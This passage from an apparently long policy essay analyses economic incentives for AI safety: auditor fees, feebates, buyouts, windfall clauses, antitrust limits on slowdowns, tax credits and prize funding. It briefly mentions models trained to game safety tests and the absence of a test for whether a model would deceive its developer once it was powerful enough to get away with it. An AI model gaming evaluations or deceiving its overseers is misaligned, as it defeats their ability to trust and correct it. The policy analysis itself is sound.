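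Competition could also encourage regulators to be lenient, since developers choose which one to hire. The government's checks are supposed to prevent this, and they should work reasonably well for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count. But a regulator that does nothing about catastrophic risk will have the same record as an excellent one until the first catastrophe. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets won't suit every situation.

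How the government pays inspectors also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models auditors who choose between expensive, thorough audits and cheap ones that find nothing. Developers can tell which kind an auditor does, but the government can't. In the cases of most interest, developers behave safely only when their auditor is thorough.

Say a thorough audit costs an extra $1 million and the government pays $1.2 million under each of three schemes. The table gives the auditor's profit in millions of dollars:

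| | Thorough auditor | Cheap auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching an unsafe developer | −1.0 | 0 |
| Same fee for every auditor | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Fee withdrawn if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour | +0.2 | 0 |

A bounty for catching unsafe developers fails because developers behave safely when audits are thorough, so a thorough auditor has nobody to catch. A cheap auditor earns no bounties either but saves the extra $1 million that a thorough audit costs. Auditors therefore stop doing thorough audits, and developers go back to being unsafe. Bova finds that a larger bounty doesn't solve the problem. A fee that the government takes back if the auditor misses a failure does encourage thorough audits, as long as the fee more than covers their extra cost. If cheap audits caught half of all unsafe developers, the fee in this example would have to exceed $1.33 million.

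This works only if the government finds out what the auditors missed. It would have to monitor accidents and near misses itself, and an auditor who discovered an earlier mistake would have a reason to keep quiet about it. The main simulations have 50 developers and 50 auditors, but the fee has a weaker effect with about ten developers, which is closer to the real industry. If the government sets the fee too high, auditors may also slow down developers whose work isn't very dangerous.

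In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on independent AI audits, and one of their sponsors argued that the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws will have to register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, or assess their own earlier work. The laws also create a voluntary official credential for auditors.

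These laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce their liability. Nine days after signing the laws, the governor ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier developers. Auditors there could make problems harder to hide, but the state would still have to decide how to turn what they saw into a score.

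### Raising the score without becoming safer

Suppose t is $10 million in the original feebate, and real improvements cost $8 million a point, but training a model to do well on the test costs only $2 million a point. A developer that gained ten points this way would spend $20 million and receive $100 million. Because the payments have to balance, its two rivals, which might have been honest, would pay that $100 million.

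Taking the money back from cheats isn't enough if they are rarely caught. With a 20% chance of being caught, this developer would still keep $80 million on average for its $20 million. To make cheating unprofitable, the government would also need to fine it more than $300 million.

Some safety scores would mislead even if no developer cheated. Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's safety index as a practical example of how to grade developers, but such grades can favour those with good written policies. Ren and colleagues, whose measure Kapelko would use to screen research grants, found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that results on many technical safety tests improve as models become more capable. A feebate based on those tests would pay developers for building more capable models.

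### What the winners do with the money

A developer that wins a payment for safety can spend it on developing AI faster. This is less of a problem for a feebate than for an ordinary grant, because the developer must earn its points before it is paid and keep them to be paid again. But the payments may have to be very large to affect a race.

In Gan's main case, a racing developer that delays by a month loses 2.75% of its expected payoff. If that payoff is $100 billion, the delay costs $2.75 billion. If a month of safety work raises the developer's score by ten points, t would have to be at least $275 million per point to make the delay worthwhile, ignoring the developer's own gain from lower risk. At that rate, developer A in the original example would receive about $8.3 billion and developer C would owe about $10.3 billion. A's payment would buy 275,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the $30,000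 price Bornstein and Bedi give.

A developer that can borrow easily may already have all the chips it wants, so the payment might change little, but one that is short of cash would probably race harder if it were paid. As with subsidies, the danger would be greater if losing developers could also cause a disaster, although C would have $10.3 billion less to race with.

### Developers that stay outside

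C would have a strong reason to leave a scheme that charged it so much. If C moved abroad, B would become the least safe developer in the scheme. At the original price of $10 million a point, B would go from receiving $75 million to paying $150 million, and might leave too. A voluntary feebate would probably collapse in this way, because every developer that expects to pay is better off outside it.

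A government could require developers that sell in its market to take part. This would give it power over foreign companies that need its customers, but not over companies that don't or over another country's state-run project. Bornstein and Bedi also worry about developers escaping in this way, which they call "AI leakage", and would give away allowances to discourage it. Kapelko admits that national AI programmes could bypass a voluntary matchmaker, but replies that rival governments are unlikely to cooperate anyway.

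### Agreeing not to improve

Developers that stay in the scheme could still defeat it by agreeing not to improve their scores. If A, B and C each spend $8 million to raise their score by one point, the gaps between them stay the same and so do the payments. By agreeing not to make the improvements, they would save $24 million in total, but the public would lose the extra safety.

Any of the three developers could gain $2 million by breaking the agreement, but with so few developers and published scores, the others would soon notice and could do the same. The Maryland auction has a similar weakness, because its theorem assumes developers compete. If they all agreed to meet only the minimum standard and the regulator broke ties at random, each would win the premium as often as before without the extra spending. Friedman's scheme might make such agreements easier to reach, since he suggests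 exempting developers from competition law so they can cooperate on safety.

A fixed benchmark would remove the reward for collusion. If the government compared every developer with a score of 60, each would earn the full $10 million for every extra point, whatever the others did. With the original scores, the payments would still balance, because those scores happen to average 60. But if all three developers improved by ten points, A would receive $300 million and B $150 million while C paid only $150 million, and taxpayers would have to cover the $300 million difference.

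## Can developers be paid to stop racing?

A feebate makes carelessness more expensive but leaves every developer in the race. Coase's reasoning suggests a more drastic deal, in which developers that waste money competing for the same prize pay one another to stop.

In the earlier contest for a $90 billion prize, three developers each spend $20 billion and expect to gain $10 billion. Suppose developer A offers to buy out B and C before anyone spends anything. If they accept $10 billion each, A collects the prize unopposed and keeps $70 billion. The deal saves the $60 billion the three would have spent racing, and they can divide that saving however they like. An equal split would give each of them $30 billion in total, three times what it could expect from racing.

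If the winner still has to spend $15 billion to build the technology, the deal saves $45 billion, and an equal split gives each developer $25 billion.

### Why everyone wants to sell last

The price B will accept depends on what it expects C to do. If C sells first, B faces only A and can expect to gain $22.5 billion from the race. B therefore has a reason to refuse $10 billion and wait, and so does C. Economists call this holdout, and it gets worse as the number of developers grows (figures in billions of dollars):

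| Developers | Each expects from racing | Left for the buyer if rivals accept that amount | Left for the buyer if each rival demands 22.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 70 | 45 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 73.1 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 75.6 | 0 |

With three or four developers, the buyer still does better than it would by racing, but with five, paying the others leaves it with nothing. The last rival could also demand much more than $22.5 billion, because A would gain by paying it any amount up to $67.5 billion to leave.

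A could try to prevent holdout by offering B and C $12 billion each on condition that both accept. If either refuses, all three go back to racing, so B and C each compare $12 billion with the $10 billion they expect from the race. But B may not believe that A would go back to the three-way race. If B refused, A could still buy out C for $10 billion and then expect $22.5 billion from racing against B, which would leave A $2.5 billion better off than in the three-way race. B would also expect $22.5 billion, without paying for C's exit.

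### Newcomers who want to be bought

The old objection to Coase, that payments attract new firms, applies here with some force. Suppose it costs $8 billion to become a serious competitor. A fourth developer would stay out of the original race because it could expect to win only $5.6 billion. After the buyout, however, a newcomer would have only A to race against and could expect to win $22.5 billion, so A would have to pay it at least that much to leave. Whether it races or takes the payment, the newcomer can expect at least $14.5 billion after the cost of entry.

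If A paid $10 billion each to B and C and then $22.5 billion each to three newcomers, it would have $2.5 billion left. It would have done better in the original race, and the newcomers would have spent $24 billion to enter.

A shortage of chips or skilled staff might keep newcomers out. But the engineers who worked for B and C could find new investors and start again, and a state-backed developer might not be for sale at any price. A government could also limit entry by law, though this would harm customers somewhat.

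### What the public would lose

The public isn't a party to the bargain and could lose from it. In the earlier price-cut example, competition lowered the price of AI work from $10 to $6 a unit and doubled sales to two billion units. If a buyout reversed this, developers would gain $2 billion a year and customers would lose $6 billion, a net loss of $4 billion. After 15 years, ignoring interest, these losses would cancel out the $60 billion saved on the contest.

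A buyout might make AI safer than a race would. In Gan's model, a developer with no rivals would choose the same slow pace as three developers under a common rule. But it would still ignore harm to the public, so AI could be more dangerous than the public would want, as well as more expensive.

### Paying with technology

Stafford and Trager, who study international technology races, suggest that the leader could share its technology with the follower in return for the follower leaving the race. The leader may lose less this way than by paying cash if the follower gains more from the technology than the leader loses by sharing it, perhaps because the two sell in different countries.

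Paying the follower in technology to leave the race also makes it a stronger competitor. Suppose each dollar the leader spends is twice as productive as the follower's. In a two-way contest for $90 billion, the leader then expects to gain $40 billion and the follower $10 billion, so technology worth slightly more than $10 billion should persuade the follower to leave. But if that technology makes the two equally productive, the follower could break its promise to stay out and expect to gain $22.5 billion from a new race. The leader's expected gain would fall to $22.5 billion too.

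The leader could reduce this risk by keeping its training methods secret and sharing only access to its finished models, which it could later revoke. The follower would then depend on a company that no longer had to compete with it, so the follower might also want a long contract or some cash.

### Promising to give away extreme profits

Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits they make from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. The clause could also slow a race by making it less profitable to win.

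If the winner of the $90 billion contest had to give half to charity, developers would compete for $45 billion. Each would spend $10 billion instead of $20 billion, but its expected gain would also halve, to $5 billion. The lower spending therefore doesn't give developers a reason to sign such an agreement. If the winner instead shared that half equally among all three developers, each would expect to gain $20 billion, but an agreement to share profits with competitors looks a lot like a cartel.

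Safety might give them a better reason. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the race modeled by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that race, a developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every developer with nothing. When developers know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety is

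s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the winner's lead in capability, and e measures how bad it is for a developer if a rival wins, from 0 (no worse than winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the winner accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

The clause replaces e with

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

where τ is the share of profits that the winner gives away. The term d measures how developers feel about the donations. It is 0 if they value a donated dollar as much as one they keep, and 1 if they consider it worthless. The table shows what happens in the same example when developers care a lot about the donations and when they care little. A payoff of 1 means a safe victory with nothing given away:

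| Share given away | Chance of avoiding disaster (d = 0.2) | Leader's expected payoff (d = 0.2) | Chance of avoiding disaster (d = 0.8) | Leader's expected payoff (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 48% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 100% | 0.85 | 64% | 0.26 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.20 |

When d is 0.2, the leader is far better off with the clause because it is much more likely to survive to enjoy the prize, even though it keeps less of it. When d is 0.8, the clause still makes AI safer, but the leader would refuse to sign. When d is 1, the clause has no effect on safety unless developers give away everything.

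Developers have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. In the paper's main example, two developers don't yet know who will lead. The chance of disaster is 23%, and both would pledge all their windfall profits if d were no more than about 0.42. With five developers, the formulas give a 45% chance of disaster and a limit on d of about 0.67.

Even 0.67 may be too low for a company with ordinary shareholders, who would probably put little value on money given to strangers. The clause looks more promising for developers controlled by charities, or if the donations went to causes the developers already wanted to support.

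Bova and colleagues make the clause take effect only if every developer signs, so no developer can hold out while the others are bound, but a single refusal would block it. They also argue that developers would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, but a leader whose lead is at least e would be fully safe anyway, so the clause would only cost it money. This happens 56% of the time in the two-developer example. A court would therefore need to enforce the promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a developer with such enormous profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

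### Mergers and OpenAI's old promise

A merger avoids some of the haggling over price because the partners share the profits afterwards. But if only two of the three developers merge, they can expect $22.5 billion between them, or $11.25 billion each, barely more than the $10 billion each could expect before. The third developer's expected gain rises from $10 billion to $22.5 billion, so every developer would prefer the others to merge. With four developers, two that merged would be worse off, expecting $5 billion each instead of $5.6 billion.

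Owning part of a rival has a weaker effect. Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to the blog post *The “Safety” Cartel*. If one of two equal developers owned that much of the other in a $90 billion contest, it would cut its own spending from $22.5 billion to about $16 billion, because it would recover part of its loss if its rival won. Their combined spending would fall from $45 billion to $38 billion.

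In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised, without asking for payment, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the promise does not appear in the principles the company published that April (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody would control it, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to help one project finish first.

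The promise would have been hard to apply anyway. OpenAI could decide for itself which projects were safety-conscious, and several might have met the two-year test at once. If every developer had made the same promise, the first to reach the trigger would have received the whole industry's help, which could have intensified the early part of the race.

### Would competition law allow a slowdown?

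Developers that agreed to slow down together might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to reduce output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an agreement to slow AI development could count as one, and that existing protections for joint research cover only part of what developers might want to do. Paying competitors to leave the market would presumably be harder to defend, since it could create a monopoly.

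Lawyers disagree about a joint slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks developers were wrong to present the slowdown as their goal when they could have agreed to develop safety procedures together and treated any delay as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law already protects such agreements.

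Companies that cooperate on safety can also agree not to improve it, the same problem described for feebates. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking protection from new competitors, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI said its existing safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver.

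Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Officials seemed more willing to clarify existing law. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited developers to bring him specific concerns, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but warns that the statement may not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

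A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has a similar limit. It would let developers share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating that bill on 1 December, and it is unclear whether the final version will include the exemption.

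Even a broad exemption would only make an agreement legal. Developers would still need a reason to keep to it.

### When developers hold back without payment

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two developers that can slow down, stop or speed up again at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and there is no danger as long as neither developer gets ahead of it. If one does, both face a disaster that would end their profits. Each developer can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety research allows, or race at full speed.

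Suppose a month of full-speed development raises a developer's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing developer. If both race, their profits grow faster than if both pace, by

0.5 × (10% − 6%) = 2% a month

If the monthly risk of disaster from racing is below 2%, both developers expect to earn more by racing, and nothing they could threaten each other with would make them pace for good. Above 2%, both would be better off pacing. But a developer whose rival races anyway can still gain by racing too, as long as the risk is no more than

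0.5 × 10% = 5% a month

Between 2% and 5%, the outcome therefore depends on what each developer expects the other to do. They can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if either one starts racing. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Above 5%, a permanent race is no longer stable, because a developer would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

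The waiver Amodei asked for would be most useful in the middle range, where talking alone could convince each developer that the other will hold back. Below 2%, talking wouldn't help, but payment could. If the risk were 1% a month and developers discounted future profits by 5% a month, racing would be worth 50 months of current profits and pacing about 33. A government would have to pay each developer the equivalent of about 17 months' profits, spread over time so that the government could stop paying if the developer sped up. A 1% monthly risk is about 11% a year, so the public might well think this worth paying for.

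Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model. If the research moved three-quarters as fast as a racing developer, the limits would fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%, because developers would give up less growth by pacing. In Gan's model, where developers can't respond to each other and no pace is perfectly safe, better safety research instead makes them race faster.

Restraint can also come too late. If developers have already gone beyond what is safe, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and the danger continues during the pause. In the example with a 3% monthly risk, two evenly matched developers would rather keep racing if the pause had to last more than about six months.

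### How secrecy weakens restraint

A threat to race works only if developers find out when a rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider what happens when a developer can hide a new model until it releases it. A developer that cheats then builds up a lead before its rival can respond, and the longer it can hide, the larger that lead becomes. Their formulas give the following limits for the example:

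| Monthly risk from racing | Longest delay before discovery that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Restraint fails even without a delay |
| 2.1% | 1 month |
| 2.5% | 6 months |
| 3% | 12 months |
| 4% | 29 months |
| 5% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage when the risk is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile. The model may also understate the problem, because it assumes that hidden AI models are harmless until release. According to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents involved in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

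Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including the evaluator METR, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. This would support restraint between developers only if rivals also learned quickly how capable the unreleased models were, and a developer would normally try hardest to keep that information from them.

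## How can funders pay for safety work that would not have happened anyway?

Developers can hold back more easily when safety research keeps up with them, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but somebody has to pay for that research. A funder gets value for money only if the work is additional, meaning it would not have happened without the payment. Nobody can observe what a developer would have done otherwise, so funders have to estimate it.

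### What a tax credit buys

A tax credit lets a company subtract a share of some kind of spending from its tax bill. Suppose a government offers a 20% credit on all safety spending, and a developer responds by raising its spending from $100 million to $120 million. The credit costs the government $24 million and produces $20 million of extra work. If half of the rise is ordinary research that the developer has relabelled as safety, the government pays the same $24 million for only $10 million of extra work. A credit on the increase alone would be far cheaper:

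| | Cost to the government | Extra safety work | Cost per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on all spending | $24 million | $20 million | $1.20 |
| The same, with half the rise relabelled | $24 million | $10 million | $2.40 |
| Credit on the increase alone | $4 million | $20 million | $0.20 |
| The same, with half the rise relabelled | $4 million | $10 million | $0.40 |

All four rows apply only if the developer wouldn't have spent more without the credit. If its safety budget would have reached $115 million anyway, only $5 million of the work is additional. Even without relabelling, each additional dollar of work then costs $4.80 under the first kind of credit and 80 cents under the second.

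The bottom half of the table also makes the credit on increases look better than it is, because the developer has less reason to respond to it. If the government measures each increase from the previous year's spending, an extra dollar this year earns the developer 20 cents now but raises next year's starting point, which costs it 20 cents next year. At 8% interest, the developer gains only about 1.5 cents. It could gain more by bunching its safety work into every other year. A fixed starting point, such as 2026 spending, would restore the full 20 cents. But after a few years of growth, most of the spending above that starting point would have happened anyway.

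### What ordinary research credits achieve

The United States already has a tax credit for research of all kinds. It pays up to 20% of spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. The simplified method sets the base at half of the average research spending over the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending therefore earns 14 cents and lowers credits over the next three years by a total of 7 cents, which makes this method a compromise between the two designs in the table.

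Hall and Van Reenen reviewed the evidence on such credits in *How effective are fiscal incentives for R&D?* (2000) and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to about a dollar of additional research, which is close to the first row of the table. But some of the research companies report is relabelled spending. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a scheme that cut the tax rate of companies whose research spending passed a threshold, and estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research these companies reported. A safety credit might do worse, because it is probably easier to describe one AI experiment as another than to pass off office costs as research.

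Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for safety and security research, to run for ten years before Congress reviews it. Developers would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, and publish their findings and a risk management policy. The group pushed for the credit in that year's US budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The law Congress passed in July instead let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, whether or not the research was about safety.

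The condition about the previous year is meant to ensure that the credit funds work that would not have happened anyway, but it may have little effect. In an example by Haykel, who works for the group, a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research gets a $10 million credit, calculated on the whole amount. If it had spent $39 million the year before, the government would pay $10 million for $1 million of extra work. A 25% credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000.

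Haykel also describes the $10 million as tax-free income for the developer. At the American corporate rate of 21%, that would save it only $2.1 million, or about 5% of its safety spending. A true credit would cut the tax bill by the full $10 million. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, an early sketch of the idea, proposes a similarly modest tax break, letting a developer deduct an extra 50% of a safety researcher's salary. At 21%, that lowers the cost of a $400,000 researcher by $42,000. A developer that makes a loss owes no tax and would get nothing from either version, so Haykel suggests the government could pay such companies in cash or let them sell their credits.

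The publication rule is probably the more useful condition, since rivals can use published research and outsiders can judge whether it relates to safety. However, the list of qualifying work is very broad and includes data privacy, fairness and research on how people work with AI, much of which customers already want. None of these conditions addresses the race between developers, and Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing a somewhat more careful developer can even be harmful.

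### Tax benefits that developers could lose

Law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a larger scheme for the United States in *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026). They estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. Politicians are reluctant to regulate because they fear falling behind China, so the professors want to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They propose a credit for safety research and tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

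This last part, which tax lawyers call recapture, would be a weak deterrent by itself. The earlier $10 million project could lower the chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. If the developer stood to lose $24 million of credits after an accident, the project would be worth only $24,000 more to it. Ten years of credits would raise that to $240,000, but the developer needs another $5 million to go ahead. Recapture also wouldn't deter a careless developer that had never claimed the credit, because it would have nothing to pay back.

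*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), an earlier version of the article, also proposed tax penalties that would rise if a developer kept breaking safety standards. These penalties could exceed the benefits the developer had received, so they would work more like the charges for risk discussed earlier. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed that version, notes that tax officials may not have the expertise to tell real safety work from a superficial version of it, and that companies could lobby for weak standards or move abroad. The proposal would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine them. That would get money to researchers sooner, but companies could most easily relabel other work as safety work in those early years.

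### Rewards instead of rules

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) places the tax credit in a wider set of rewards that encourage companies to compete on safety, whereas ordinary regulation relies on orders and penalties. Arbel argues that rewards are politically realistic while Washington opposes new rules, and that they could pay for the knowledge that later rules will need.

Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. Arbel points out that the companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed what they spent it on. This is a fair answer to the objection that rich AI developers don't need a subsidy. But the Act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit alone can't explain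 the results. Safety research also has no equivalent of the test by which a drug regulator decides whether each medicine works.

Arbel accepts that developers might relabel capability research as safety. He argues that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, since developers already have all the incentive they need to work on capabilities and would risk their reputations. But a developer could also profit from relabelling without diverting anything. If it describes $10 million of research it was already doing as safety work, a 25% credit pays it $2.5 million.

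He would also give customers a tax credit of perhaps 10% on AI that meets a safety standard. A travel agency that spends $100,000 a year on AI would save $10,000, enough to pay for a safeguard that protects only strangers. Foreign developers would also have a reason to meet the standard, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. But most of the money would go to customers who had already chosen a certified product. If all of Anthropic's sales had qualified in the first half of 2026, the credit would have cost about $1.6 billion even if no customers had changed supplier.

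Developers with good safety records could also get priority for government contracts and faster security clearances. A patent system with modest licence fees could let inventors earn money from a safety method while their rivals use it. Arbel's cheapest suggestion is a presidential medal for safety research. He cites a workplace-safety programme whose members get little more than a flag and a public listing, yet have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But companies volunteer for the programme, and those that do were probably safer to begin with, so the figure doesn't show how many injuries the recognition prevented.

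### Paying for results

A tax credit pays for effort whether or not it produces results. Under pull funding, a funder promises money in advance and pays only when somebody delivers a specified result. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposed this for AI safety, with rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for major breakthroughs, for example in understanding how models work internally.

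Pull funding isn't necessarily cheaper than a grant. If a project costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success, a funder that gives grants to many such projects pays an average of $50 million for each success. A team that has to cover its own costs won't try for a prize of less than $50 million, and its investors will want extra for the risk. The advantage of pull funding is that the funder doesn't have to know who is likely to succeed.

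Paying for results, like paying for effort, may fund work that would have happened anyway. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody will solve a problem by 2030 without a prize, and a $50 million prize raises that chance to 80%. The funder then expects to pay $40 million (80% of $50 million) for a 20-percentage-point increase, or $200 million per additional solution.

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse and Valet, 2024), a proposal from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes a pull programme for the European Union. The EU would publish a series of milestones, each combining a level of safety with a level of general performance. The performance requirement would rule out models that are safe but useless, such as one that refuses to answer anything. The first developer to reach a milestone would collect a fixed reward, and the others could compete for the next. Any company or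 university could take part and use any method, though the EU might require participants to be based in Europe or to release their models openly.

Independent testers would try to make each model misbehave, a practice known as red teaming, and others would check their findings. Rehse and Valet want many testers with different methods, because a developer can easily prepare for a single known test. For example, if the test only checked for certain forbidden words, a developer could train its model to avoid them, and the model could still produce dangerous content. To measure general performance, they suggest public comparisons in which people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them.

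### How large should the reward be?

Developers know better than the EU what a milestone would cost them, but they have a reason to exaggerate the cost. Rehse and Valet propose a survey that makes exaggeration expensive. Each developer states the smallest reward for which it would compete and the most it would pay for an advanced AI chip. It must then buy chips at the price named by another developer that asked for a similar reward. Developers with expensive plans probably value chips more, so one that overstates its costs should pay too much for its chips.

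In a hypothetical example, a developer that values a chip at €25,000 raises the reward by €10 million by exaggerating. It has a 30% chance of winning the reward, so it expects to gain €3 million. However, the exaggerating developer is also matched with one that values chips at €35,000, and it loses €10,000 on each chip it buys. The EU would have to make it buy at least 300 chips to cancel out the expected gain. With only a few frontier developers, one company's answer could have a large effect on the reward, and the companies could also agree to exaggerate together. Rehse and Valet recognise the danger of collusion but think that a rough estimate is better than none. When in doubt, they would rather set the reward too high than too low.

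Describing the result in advance is the harder problem. The EU could promise to pay for a model that answers 99% of a set of factual questions correctly, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developer once it was powerful enough to get away with it. If a funder uses a poor substitute for that test, it may pay for a model that passes but would still deceive its developer. Developers could also game the test, as they could a safety score in a feebate.

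The milestones that are easiest to specify may be the ones developers are most likely to reach without a reward. Rehse and Valet use factual accuracy as their main example, but customers lose money when a chatbot invents facts, so they already pay developers to prevent it. A reward for making models refuse to help with weapons would address a problem that customers mostly ignore, and testers can at least measure refusals. If the EU made winners publish the methods they used, it could benefit from the reward even when the winner would have reached the milestone anyway.

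### The vaccine promise

Rehse and Valet compare their programme with an advance market commitment, in which funders promise to buy a product at a fixed price if someone develops it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion under such a commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Three vaccines qualified, and by 2020 they had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to a review by Kremer, Levin and Snyder that the ZEW proposal cites.

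It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Companies already sold one pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries and had others in late stages of development, so the money mainly encouraged them to build factories and supply poor countries sooner. That may well have been worth $1.5 billion, but it is weaker evidence that a promise to pay can produce something nobody yet knows how to make, which is what Rehse and Valet think safe AI requires.

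Funders also paid only for doses that countries ordered and partly paid for themselves. A vaccine that met the specification but that nobody wanted would therefore have earned nothing, whereas it could have won a prize. In an AI version, a funder might pay $3 million towards each of the first 20 licences for a monitoring tool, provided that the AI developer buying the licence paid the other $2 million. The funder would pay at most $60 million, and nothing for a useless tool. But if the tool mainly protected people outside the company, developers might refuse to pay even $2 million for a very good one. A government would then have to cover the whole price or require developers to use the tool, and the buyers' choices would no longer show how useful it was.

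### Who pays for independent research now?

Grants suit work whose results nobody can specify in advance. A grant is more likely to fund additional work if it goes to research that developers are unlikely to do themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) tries to identify such research from what companies publish and what they have an incentive to study. It warns that neglect alone is a poor reason to fund something. A funder should also ask whether the approach is promising, whether it could do harm, and who is best placed to do it. For example, universities might be particularly good at studying models' internal workings.

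*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the main charitable funders. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information, and a few grants may appear twice because some funders give to others. Amounts are in millions of dollars:

| | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
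| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |

Including smaller funders, the total rises from about $550 million in 2025 to about $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is still only 0.6% of the $310 billion a year that Jones considers the minimum for the United States. More than half of the money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

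In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that organisations such as Redwood Research clearly wouldn't exist without charitable support. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and OpenAI brought Redwood in to analyse the Hugging Face attack the following summer. Berger has an interest in saying that such organisations need charity, but the claim is plausible. An organisation that looks for faults in developers' models has few customers apart from the developers, and it would lose much of its independence if it relied on them.

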